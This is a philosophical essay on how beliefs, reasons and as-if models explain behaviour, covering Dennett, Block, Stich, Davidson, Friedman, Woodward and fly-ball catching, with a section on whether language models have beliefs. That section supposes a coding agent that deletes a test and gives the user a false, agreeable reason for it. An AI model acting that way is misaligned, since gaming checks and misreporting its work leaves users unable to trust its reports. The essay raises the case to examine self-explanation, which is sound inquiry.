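Dennett admitted that this looks awkward, because genes want nothing and the argument therefore seems to base real human purposes on metaphorical ones. He answered that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another even though nothing represents that reason. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He also held that when two accounts of what a feature is for fit its history equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct.

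A defender of Searle can accept the history and still reject the conclusion. Hearts evolved too, and nobody says they pump only in a derived sense. Evolution may likewise have produced brains whose thoughts are about things in their own right. The robot story doesn't rule this out, but it does remove one common reason for denying that artefacts have wants, which is that someone else made them for their own purposes. Anyone who still thinks brains have something the robot lacks has to say what it is.

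Dennett's argument also weakens the authority of people who explain themselves. If what a state means depends on its history and surroundings, the person in that state has no special access to its meaning. He thought the robot's reports on its own states would still be very good evidence, probably the best easily available. His example of a newly hatched cuckoo is more troubling for self-explanation. The chick rolls the other eggs out of the nest because the chicks that hatched from them would compete with it for food, but it surely has no inkling of this. An observer can correctly say that it acts to get rid of rivals, and leave open how far the reason is the cuckoo's own. A person who says "I did it to get rid of a rival" is claiming that the reason was hers, which as-if agency alone does not establish.

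### Aunt Bertha in a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. He targeted a definition he had built from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if it can give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

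Block then described a machine that meets the definition. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might keep the replies consistent by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and so on. Every reply is sensible, but Block wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the only intelligence it shows is that of its programmers.

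Block compared it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. Jones appears to be a genius until somebody notices how he does it. Block accepted that a thinker could work differently from people. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found that they process information differently. He ruled out only certain ways of producing the behaviour, because they lack the necessary richness, and he admitted he couldn't say much about what this richness is.

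The obvious objection is that the table would be too big. Take a conversation of only 100 words, which lasts about a minute, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each word can be any of the 10,000, so the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

Most possible hundred-word strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, or 10²⁰ for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block estimated that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also described a smaller machine that stores a branching tree, with a single reply to each possible remark. Only the judge's fifty sentences can then vary, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

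So no real system that can talk sensibly about anything for even a minute does it by looking up whole conversations. It must build its replies out of parts that it uses in many conversations. Behaviour is therefore strong evidence about what is inside a system. But Block's machine is still conceivable despite these numbers, because its workings are easy to describe and follow. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. Dennett's thesis is also a claim of this kind, about what it is to be a believer, so he can't answer Block just by showing that there aren't enough atoms to build the machine.

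The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon suggested a further condition when they wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential growth of search. Sensible replies would then count only if the system produced them without such growth. Block replied that adding this condition would concede his point that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He also thought the condition was hard to state. If a thinker has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, since their brains may only delay it for long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, a smaller system similar to the table may also qualify.

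The table also raises a difficulty for Dennett's account of real patterns. The table is a bit map of conversation, with every item listed separately. An observer who treats the machine as Aunt Bertha, with her opinions and dislikes, can describe its output far more briefly and predict its replies to remarks that nobody has tried. The pattern of beliefs and desires is therefore real by Dennett's criterion, and it even has a source in the programmers' idea of Aunt Bertha. But nothing in the machine corresponds to any one of her beliefs. Suppose one entry has her say that she took her umbrella because she expected rain. An engineer could alter that entry without changing any other remark she might make about the weather. If somebody persuades a real woman that it will be dry, her answers, her choice of shoes and her plans for the washing all change together. An observer who only exchanges messages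 with the two could never detect this difference, but it would be obvious to anyone who opened the machine.

### A body run from Mars

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a computer on Mars that controls a human body by radio, using stored instructions for what an ordinary person would do in any circumstances. The body behaves normally, but the critic says it has no beliefs.

Dennett had already partly accepted a similar example in 1980, when he wrote that if some "people" turned out to be organic puppets under Martian control, the discovery would upset what we thought we knew about them as believers and moral agents. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, written some thirty years before its 2011 reprint, Stephen Stich asked why it should. The puppets are as predictable from the intentional stance as before, so by Dennett's definition they are still believers. Stich agreed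 with Dennett's reaction to the puppets and thought the definition was wrong.

An interpretationist's best reply is that the critic has drawn the boundary of the system in the wrong place. If living Martians steer the body, the beliefs and wants behind its behaviour are theirs. Similarly, when sensible remarks come out of a two-way radio, we attribute the intelligence to the speaker at the other end, not to the radio. If a computer full of stored instructions does the steering, the example is Block's table again, located far from the body it controls.

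This reply is reasonable, but it requires the interpreter to ask what controls the body, which is a question about causes. Suppose the puppet picks up an umbrella and says, "I thought it would rain." Its operator on Mars can't get wet and moved the arm to avoid making the neighbours suspicious. The puppet's explanation is false, even though it fits everything the neighbours will ever see.

### The thermostat that knows about Winnipeg

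Dennett thought an interpretationist could say something about the inside of a system. In *True Believers*, he argued that his apparently shallow test severely limits how a genuine believer can be organised. He made the case by starting with a thermostat and gradually improving it.

It is too generous to credit an ordinary thermostat with even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, because it has no concept of a room or a boiler. With a different sensor and switch, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states mean only that something, *A*, is not *F* enough, and that doing *K* will make it more *F*. The only reason to say they concern heat is that somebody has connected the device to a heat sensor and a boiler.

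Dennett first gives the thermostat more ways to find out about the temperature. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. An eye that can do more than detect shivers needs a great deal of extra structure behind it. Dennett then gives the device more to do, such as choosing the boiler's fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each of the device's states now has many possible causes, and the device can use each state in many further pieces of reasoning.

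Each addition to the device rules out some interpretations of its states. The sight of shivering people, a spoken complaint and a date in a Canadian winter can each produce the same state, which can lead to an order for fuel. It is very hard to interpret that state as being about the water level in a tank, or to use the device to control a water tank. Eventually only one interpretation works in practice, though Dennett insisted that there are always others in principle. The device and its surroundings also constrain each other. If an engineer froze the device in one state, it would work properly only in very particular surroundings. If she moved it without freezing it, it would detect the change and go into a new state to suit. Dennett thought that this close fit between a system's organisation and its surroundings is what people mean when they say that the system contains a representation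 of the world.

Dennett credited McCarthy with a helpful comparison to codebreaking, in which a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how quickly this happens. A code that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, or 88 bits of uncertainty. Because English is so regular, each letter of the coded message removes about 3.2 bits. After about 28 letters (88 ÷ 3.2), usually only one key still gives a readable message. In this comparison, one day of a person's behaviour is a far longer message. The comparison fails in one respect. A coded message has an author who meant one thing by it, but Dennett, as the case of Ella showed, denied that there is any such original text behind a person's behaviour.

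The improved thermostat is a good answer to the objection that interpretationism treats people and lecterns alike, but it is less effective against Block. Dennett expected a believer to have elaborate internal organisation because handling a tenth more inputs, or recognising a tenth more words, tends to make a system more complex by orders of magnitude. A brain is finite and fast, so it must have some very economical way of representing things. Block could agree with all of this, since he made the same point about the size of the table. But he thought that the right kind of processing is part of what it is to think, while Dennett thought it is something that any real believer turns out to need. Since no table of the required size exists, they would give the same verdict on every system anyone will ever meet.

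Dennett thought that observers first discover that the intentional stance works on a system, and then interpret some of its internal states as representations because of what those states do in regulating behaviour. In his view, only this role could make an internal state a representation. A critic of Dennett would instead look for representations inside the system first and then decide whether it has beliefs.

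### Forgetting, miscalculating and pretending

Stich was a friendlier critic than Searle or Block. He thought that Dennett's theory was close to the truth but would be better without its ideal of perfect rationality and its instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only tools for calculating what someone will do.

He illustrated the trouble with ideal rationality through the example of a boy who runs a lemonade stand and gives a customer two cents too little change. Anyone would assume the boy isn't yet good at sums, but by Dennett's procedure the customer should first wonder whether he thinks quarters are worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat. Similarly, an astronaut may send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. A perfectly rational agent never forgets or miscalculates, so an observer who assumes perfect rationality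 can't give these explanations. People also explain their own behaviour this way all the time, as when the woman gets wet and says she forgot her umbrella.

Dennett had a point about some failures of reason. Stich compares two workers after an explosion at their factory. Oscar had data that logically implied an equation, which every safety engineer knows is a sign of danger. But nobody could have derived the equation then, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months later. Otto's job was to order an evacuation when a red light flashed. He says he knew the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to give the order. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed. People readily excuse Oscar but suspect Otto is hiding something.

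Stich explains this by proposing that we compare other people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. When we say that a woman believes it will rain, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "It will rain." We can easily imagine making Oscar's mistake or the boy's, so these cases cause no difficulty, but we start to doubt that Otto believed what he says he did because we can't imagine making his mistake.

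Dennett sometimes argued that evolution would have made real creatures nearly rational. Stich answered that natural selection rewards useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will acquire many false beliefs about food, but it will do very well if there is plenty else to eat. Dennett's better reply was that people learn from experience how others tend to go wrong, but add this knowledge to a framework that starts from what it would be rational to believe and do. The two theories may then make much the same predictions. Stich's theory is more natural for self-explanation, though, because it can treat "I forgot" as an ordinary explanation, whereas for Dennett it strictly marks a failure of the intentional stance.

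To explain his instrumentalism, Dennett imagined two robots that match a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's as closely as we like. Sally's program works differently but produces the same actions, apart from some differences in delays and slips. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the behaviour of all three equally well, so an observer who ascribes them makes no claim about the mechanism. Dennett wanted ascriptions of belief to be independent of mechanism partly to protect moral responsibility. If having beliefs required a particular organisation in the brain, scientists might find that people lack it, which would mean that nobody had ever acted for a reason.

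Stich accepted that risk. On his view, beliefs are internal states that help to cause behaviour, and if nothing in the brain is organised as we assume, there are no beliefs. Dennett objected that people who share a belief may have very little in common internally. In his example, a Frenchman called Jacques shoots a man in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him, Tom reads about it in *The Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder there, but their histories and concerns are so different that they can hardly be in the same internal state. Stich replied that their states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation. This makes ascriptions of belief rather vague, but they can still refer to causes of behaviour.

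In some of his early work, Dennett called beliefs "idealized fictions" that help us predict and explain what people do. Mental fictionalists develop this idea and treat ascriptions of belief and desire as useful pretence. They hold that people talk as if others had beliefs inside them, much as the gardener talks as if her lawn were thirsty, and that such talk can be apt without being literally true. Adam Toon defends a version of mental fictionalism in his book *Mind as Metaphor*.

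A pretence can explain something if it picks out a real cause. "The lawn is thirsty" explains the brown patches when the soil is dry. If a fungus has caused them, the remark is a mistake, and watering won't help. Similarly, the pretence that a woman has a thought about rain inside her can explain why she took her umbrella, provided that it picks out some real condition that the forecast produced in her and that led her to take it. That condition explains her action, and talk of belief is a convenient way to refer to it. If there is no such condition, the pretence makes her action intelligible but doesn't explain it. A fictionalist therefore needs to know about causes as much as Stich does. He also has the difficult task of saying what pretending is without ascribing beliefs and intentions to the people who do it.

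### Do language models have beliefs?

When philosophers invented these examples, no machine could talk sensibly about any topic. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now can. Their makers train them to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, and usually train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model, which nobody can do with a brain. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether such systems have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide the question into whether the models have internal representations of the world and whether they are disposed to act in ways that promote goals.

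No real system could be Block's table, including a language model. But Block also described a more modest machine, which would only have to converse as well as most people do. It would combine a fairly small stock of stored conversations with tricks like those Joseph Weizenbaum used in the 1960s in a program that imitated a psychiatrist. That program picked out key words, so any remark about a father prompted a question about the speaker's father. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Sceptics who say that language models have memorised a vast amount of text and rely on shallow shortcuts are in effect saying that these models are machines of this sort.

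Testing a model on cases it can't have stored can help show whether it computes its answers or looks them up. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. At first the network got every training example right but did badly on new ones, as a lookup table would. After much more training, it learned a general method, did well on new examples too, and lost the parts that had stored the answers.

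Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. After training, its moves were nearly always legal. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A model trained only on games that began with three of Othello's four possible opening moves did equally well on games that began with the fourth.

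These results show that training a network to predict can give it something better than a table. They don't show how much a large chatbot relies on memory, because the models were small and their tasks were narrow. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite studies in which a model's output depends on its internal activity as one would expect if that activity represented something. They conclude that language models represent the world.

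A map represents the world but has no beliefs, so representing the world isn't enough for having beliefs. For an interpretationist, a system's beliefs and desires depend on what it does. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald applied this view to language models in 2024. They argued that when a model makes up a new name for a new thing, some of its output can be meaningful only if the model is a genuine speaker. An interpretationist can readily accept that it is one if beliefs and intentions explain its behaviour well, however it works internally.

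Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that a program which only produces text doesn't act by arguing that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. They mention experiments with older models in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. One model made more generous offers after it had played the other role. This is weak evidence of a plan, since a model trained on human writing might just reproduce what people tend to do in that position. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other software, provide much stronger evidence. They break a task into steps, write programs, run tests and try something else when a test fails. An observer who wants to predict what such an agent will do next can hardly avoid asking what it is trying to achieve and what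 state it thinks the files are in.

Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for doubt. A coding agent gets its goals from the user's instructions. It starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Its behaviour also reflects both its instructions and different stages of training, and this mixture of influences may not form a coherent set of desires. The first reason is the weakest, because an employee who does what she is told still wants to do it, and Dennett's robot got its original goal from the sleeper. The lack of memory is a design choice that companies can change. The mixture of influences is more serious, because it affects whether there is any pattern for an observer to find.

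The same is true of the threat that Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious, which is that a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent that wants to win at chess today is not the one that was writing poetry yesterday. In Dennett's terms, the observer then has to find the pattern within a single session. That should be possible in a long coding task, but a short exchange contains too little behaviour to tell one set of beliefs and desires from another.

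The other reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and that the model often says things it doesn't believe. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for tests of how consistently a model keeps its strategies in games when the prompt changes. They expect the question to be easier to answer for those who, like Fodor, think beliefs are internal representations with the right causal role, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. But to count as beliefs, its internal states would also have to guide its behaviour stably, so the same tests matter on either view.

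If models aim to please, we could still attribute beliefs to them, but we would have less reason to trust their explanations of their own behaviour. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test and tells the user it did so because the test was out of date. If its one lasting goal is to please her, that goal explains both the deletion and the reason it gave, and the agent would have offered an equally agreeable reason if the test had been good.

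## When a model of an action explains it

A falling barometer predicts a storm very well but doesn't explain it, because falling air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down or smashing the instrument has no effect on the weather. Like the barometer, the neighbour's umbrella in the earlier example predicted an outcome without explaining it.

Some philosophers have held that predicting something is enough to explain it, a view called predictivism. Gervais, in an article on dynamical models of the mind, links this view to the worry that a model that predicts a system's future from regularities and starting conditions merely describes the system. A model of a person's beliefs and desires raises the same worry, especially if, as Dennett thought, we ascribe beliefs and desires because doing so predicts behaviour well.

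### The billiard player who does not calculate

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that scientists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. His first example was the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, *s* = ½*gt*². It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air, but it fails badly for a feather. Friedman thought it was foolish to ask in the abstract whether normal air pressure is close enough to zero for the formula to work, because one has to drop the object to find out.

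Friedman then invented a theory about trees, in which leaves are positioned as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. Leaves don't seek or know anything, but the theory correctly predicts that they will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, and less so where something shades that side. For a human example, he used one he had first given with the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage, in which an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the complicated formulas for the best angles and could work them out in a flash. Friedman did not believe that players do this, but he was confident in the theory because nobody could be an expert without somehow reaching much the same results. He used a similar argument to defend the economic theory that firms maximise their expected returns, since firms that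 don't come close to doing so tend to go out of business.

Friedman thought that people's explanations of their own behaviour were not a relevant test of theories about them. In his examples, the billiard player says that he "just figures it out" and then rubs a rabbit's foot to make sure, and a businessman says that he sets his prices at average cost.

One of his readers recalled in an essay for Evonomics being dumbfounded by the analogy in 1967, and objected that we learn nothing about billiard players from it. Kay makes a similar comparison with the footballer David Beckham. Physics accurately describes Beckham's play, but he may be unable to do the calculations, and they do not produce his shots.

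Whether the player really calculates doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the next shot, but it matters when conditions change. Suppose the table's owner fits a slower cloth and tells the player exactly how much slower it is. A player who really calculated would change one number and play as well as before, but a player who had trained his arm on the old cloth would leave his first few shots short. Friedman thought that a theory includes the conditions under which it works and that scientists revise those conditions with experience. He could therefore reply that the as-if theory applies only to familiar tables, but he would learn of this restriction only by watching the player miss.

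Friedman himself offered a better explanation of the leaves. Sunlight helps leaves to grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun, and this passive process has the same result as deliberate movement would. He preferred this account because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, not because its assumptions are more realistic. The two accounts also lead to different predictions. If somebody put up a screen at noon, leaves that could move at once would rearrange themselves, but real leaves would stay where they were. The growth account explains how the leaves came to be where they are, while the as-if theory only describes where they end up.

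### Davidson's "because"

The billiard player does no calculation, whereas a person who explains her own action usually has the belief and desire she mentions. Even so, she may not have acted because of them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson raised this problem in 1963.

*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) sets out the theory that a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose a man turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. He turns on the light intentionally, because he wants to and knows that he is doing it, but he does not alert the burglar intentionally, because he neither wants to nor knows that he is doing so.

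Davidson also claimed that the reason causes the action. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason she did it. The missing idea, Davidson wrote, is that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", and he could make sense of this "because" only as a causal one. If the woman with the umbrella expects rain and has also promised to return the umbrella to a colleague, either reason would make it sensible to take it, but she may have taken it for only one of them.

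The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had taken a different view in her book *Intention* (1957). Aristotle had presented practical reasoning as a kind of argument from something a person wants to something she can do. Anscombe thought it would generally be absurd to read this as describing what goes on in people's minds, since they rarely go through such steps. In a passage that Dennett quotes with approval, she wrote that Aristotle's account describes "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". The woman may reach for her umbrella without thinking about it. But if somebody keeps asking her why, her answers will follow that order: she is reaching for it to take it with her, and taking it to keep off the rain.

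But such an order also exists for the other reason, since she is taking the umbrella to her office, and taking it there to return it. Anscombe's followers could answer that what she does next will show which order she is following, for example whether she hands the umbrella over when she arrives. This is a good test, but Davidson could say that it works only because a woman moved by the promise would behave differently from one moved by the forecast.

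Critics of Davidson's theory objected that reasons and actions are too closely connected in meaning for one to cause the other. On one version of this objection, giving a reason is only redescribing the action. Davidson replied that we can also describe a pain as the one the dentist's drill caused, and this doesn't make the drilling and the pain the same event.

A more serious difficulty is that people can usually say why they did something without observing themselves or looking for evidence, and it is hard to see how anyone could know about a cause in that way. Davidson replied that people are sometimes persuaded of a causal connection without direct inductive evidence, but Speaks points out that this doesn't explain how such self-knowledge is possible. If Davidson was right about "because", the woman's special authority on what she believes and wants may not extend to which of her beliefs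 made her act.

Not everyone accepts that the "because" has to be causal. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have all met Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. He supports the causal theory on different grounds, arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons had no influence on their actions. This is a good argument that reasons in general influence actions, but it doesn't help us choose between the forecast and the promise, because taking the umbrella would be no coincidence in either case.

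One can also accept that explanations by reasons are causal without accepting all of Davidson's theory. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, separates the claim that these explanations are causal from the claim that reasons are mental events or states that cause the body to move. Someone who accepts only the first claim can ask what made a difference to the woman's action without looking for an event in her head that was her reason.

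Davidson later showed that even a causal connection isn't enough. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. The climber's belief and desire caused the man to fall, but he didn't drop him on purpose. As Brewer puts it, letting go does not depend on the climber's reasons in the right way. Philosophers have found it very hard to say what the right way is, and Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'.

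### The sign in the restaurant window

Some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought Dennett's view implied that beliefs have no causal power. He answered in a footnote about a restaurant with a sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, because it more reliably makes people in New York believe that lunch is free. Changing the colour of the lettering will affect the size of the crowd less than changing what the words mean. Dennett concluded that beliefs and meanings are the right level at which to predict and explain the sign's effects.

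This is better evidence of causal power than predictive success alone, because the owner can change the wording and count the customers. Comparing New York with Tokyo is a poor experiment, since the cities differ in many other ways. Alternating the English sign with a Japanese one in Tokyo would be better. The Japanese sign looks completely different, but it would have much the same effect there as the English one has in New York. The two signs have in common the beliefs they produce in people who read them.

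The experiment would show that the belief brings people in, but not why any particular customer came. Someone who read the sign and was glad of a free lunch may have gone in to get out of the rain.

### Interventions, mechanisms and useful falsehoods

*Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises the philosopher James Woodward's general theory of explanation, which is based on the idea of an intervention. On this theory, *C* causes *E* if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E*, or the probability of *E*, and would do so only by way of *C*. To explain why *E* has its actual value, one gives a causal generalisation and the actual value of *C*. Together, these must let one work out the actual value of *E* and how *E* would have differed if *C* had been different.

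This excludes some things that only look like explanations. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Everyone who takes the pills as he does avoids pregnancy, but the pills don't explain why he did, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

A generalisation can explain something without holding everywhere. A spring's pull is proportional to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks. Woodward uses "invariance" to mean the range of interventions under which a generalisation still holds. The umbrella rule from the first section, *p* × *w* > *c*, is more like the law of the spring than the law of gravity. It will not hold on a morning when the house is on fire, but it can still explain what the woman does on ordinary mornings.

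Woodward's theory doesn't require knowledge of what is inside a system. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. Otherwise the model just redescribes the phenomenon. In Kaplan's version of the rule, the variables must correspond to parts of the mechanism, or to the activities and organisation of those parts, and the relations among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts.

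Craver applied this standard strictly. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built a mathematical model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. They derived many electrical properties of neurons from it, and they gave a role to channels in the cell membrane that open and close. But they did not know which molecules opened and closed the channels, so Craver counted the model as only a sketch of a mechanism. By this standard, the explanation "because I thought it would rain" is a very rough sketch.

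Doctors often know that a drug works without knowing how. If a randomised trial shows that it cures an infection, a doctor can truly say that a patient got better because she took it and would otherwise have stayed ill. For Woodward, this is already a causal explanation. Craver would want to know what the drug does in the body. The two demands needn't conflict, because explaining why the patient recovered is different from explaining how the drug cured her.

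Some philosophers deny that an explanation must always describe the mechanism, even in neuroscience. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, analyses a mathematical model that, in her view, explains without meeting the mapping requirement. She compares it to the "minimal models" that Robert Batterman described in physics, which explain why very different systems behave alike by showing that most of their details make no difference. Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, describes explanations that identify a mathematical function that a system computes and show how computing it in the system's normal surroundings amounts to exercising some ability. On this approach, one might say that the billiard player's brain computes a function from the positions of the balls to the direction of the cue, without claiming that it goes through a physicist's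 calculations.

A strict mapping requirement also excludes models that contain deliberate falsehoods, though scientists often use such models. Bokulich (2017), in *Models and Explanation*, argues that such a model can explain a phenomenon if it correctly captures how the phenomenon would change if other things changed, and if scientists can justify where and how far to trust it. For example, light rays don't exist according to the wave theory of light, but they account for the sharp shadow of a building and show where the shadow would fall if the sun were lower.

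Bokulich drops Woodward's requirement that one could in principle bring the changes about by intervening. This lets her include mathematical explanations that mention no causes, but it brings back an old problem. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. She replies that every theory of non-causal explanation faces this problem, and she has proposed a solution. Keeping Woodward's requirement is safer for explanations of human action, because the examples of the barometer and the neighbour's umbrella raise the same problem.

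Philosophers also disagree about whether the falsehoods themselves help to explain. Michael Strevens thinks that only the true parts of a model explain, and that the false parts indicate what made no difference. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would hardly change the prediction. For example, biologists treat animal populations as infinitely large when they work out the best height for a crow to drop a walnut from to crack it. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, thinks that departures from the truth make explanation easier, and that those who want to set them aside should have to say why. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds in her book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* that people understand something by grasping causal patterns, and that an idealisation can help them do so directly. Catherine Elgin has a similar view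 and speaks of "felicitous falsehoods".

Perfect rationality is an idealisation of this kind, and the umbrella rule shows when it is harmless. Suppose the woman never weighs costs and probabilities, but just takes her umbrella if the radio announcer says that rain is "likely", a word he uses when the chance is above 60 per cent. Under the rule, she takes it when the chance is above 20 per cent. On a morning when the chance is 70 or 10 per cent, the rule gives the right answer, and correcting it would change nothing. At 30 per cent, it wrongly predicts that she takes the umbrella. So an idealised explanation of her behaviour may be good for most mornings and useless for some. But if she took the umbrella only because of her promise, "she expected rain" isn't a simplified version of the truth, because it names the wrong reason.

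### What different actions have in common

Explaining an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires shows what its various ways of getting food have in common, which the chemistry of its movements doesn't show. Bennett accepts that each movement, taken on its own, has a chemical explanation that is deeper and more general than an explanation in terms of what the animal wants. But someone who knows that the animal wants food can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing how. This is why Bennett requires talk of beliefs to unify otherwise unrelated episodes.

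Bennett also uses this condition to decide between rival ascriptions. When a monkey gives its alarm call for a leopard, it may want the other monkeys to believe that a leopard is near, or it may only want them to climb a tree. If they always respond by climbing a tree, we can't tell which it wants. But suppose they respond to news of a leopard in several ways, depending on where they are, and the monkey calls whenever any of these responses would be useful. The only thing these occasions have in common is that the others could use the information that a leopard is near. This supports the more ambitious ascription, that the monkey wants the others to believe there is a leopard nearby.

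Strevens would regard this variety as a weakness. He requires the processes that fit a single explanation to be similar in their fundamental physics. If they aren't, he counts the explanation as shallow unless something further explains why they go together. It is puzzling if very different processes keep having the same result. With animals, though, there is often a further explanation, because evolution and learning preserve whatever movements bring in food, however much those movements differ.

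### Catching a fly ball

Catching a ball hit high into the air is a good test of these ideas, because researchers have compared an as-if model with rules that a fielder could actually follow. Richard Dawkins wrote in 1976 that a person who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations to predict its path. In the simplest version of this model, the fielder works out where the ball will land, runs straight there and waits.

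In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that a fielder could manage with much less. Suppose that the ball is coming straight towards him and that air resistance is negligible. It has a horizontal speed *v* and stays in the air for a time *T*. At time *t*, its height above his eyes is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If he is standing where it will land, its horizontal distance from him is *v*(*T* − *t*). If he looks up at it at an angle *α*, then

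tan *α* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) ÷ *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* ÷ 2*v*.

The time of landing cancels out, and tan *α* increases at a steady rate. The increase slows down if the fielder is too far back and speeds up if he is too far forward. The rate is also steady for a fielder who runs in at a constant speed *u* and reaches the landing point at the same moment as the ball, because the horizontal distance between them is (*v* + *u*)(*T* − *t*), and tan *α* = *gt* ÷ 2(*v* + *u*).

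The table gives the values of tan *α* for a ball that travels 80 metres in four seconds.

| Fielder | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at the landing point | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.735 |
| Stands 10 m too far back | 0.210 | 0.392 | 0.490 |
| Stands 10 m too far forward | 0.294 | 0.653 | 1.470 |
| Starts 10 m too far back, runs in at 2.5 m/s | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.653 |

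So the fielder can follow a simple rule: run forwards if the increase is slowing down, and backwards if it is speeding up. If he keeps the increase steady, he will meet the ball without ever knowing where it would land.

Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser doubted that fielders do this, because people are bad at judging acceleration by eye. In 1995 they proposed that, when a ball goes to one side, the fielder runs so that the ball's image keeps moving in a straight line against the background. Their model predicts a slightly curved path and varying speed, whereas the simple as-if model predicts a straight run. They filmed fielders chasing high balls, partly with a camera on the fielder's shoulder. The fielders' paths were curved, and the ball's image rose in a nearly straight line. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes had also found that fielders are usually still running when the ball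 arrives, rather than waiting at the landing point.

These observations count against the simple as-if model, but a fielder could know where the ball will land and still take a curved path or arrive at the last moment. All three models predict that he will catch the ball, and the paths they predict are often similar. In 2009, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested the models against each other by asking experienced players to catch balls in virtual reality and changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. The players moved as Chapman's rule predicts, and not as they would have if they were keeping the image on a straight line or running to a landing point they had worked out. Chapman's rule may be incomplete, since good fielders sometimes turn their backs on the ball, run, and look for it again, which seems to require at least a rough idea of where it is going.

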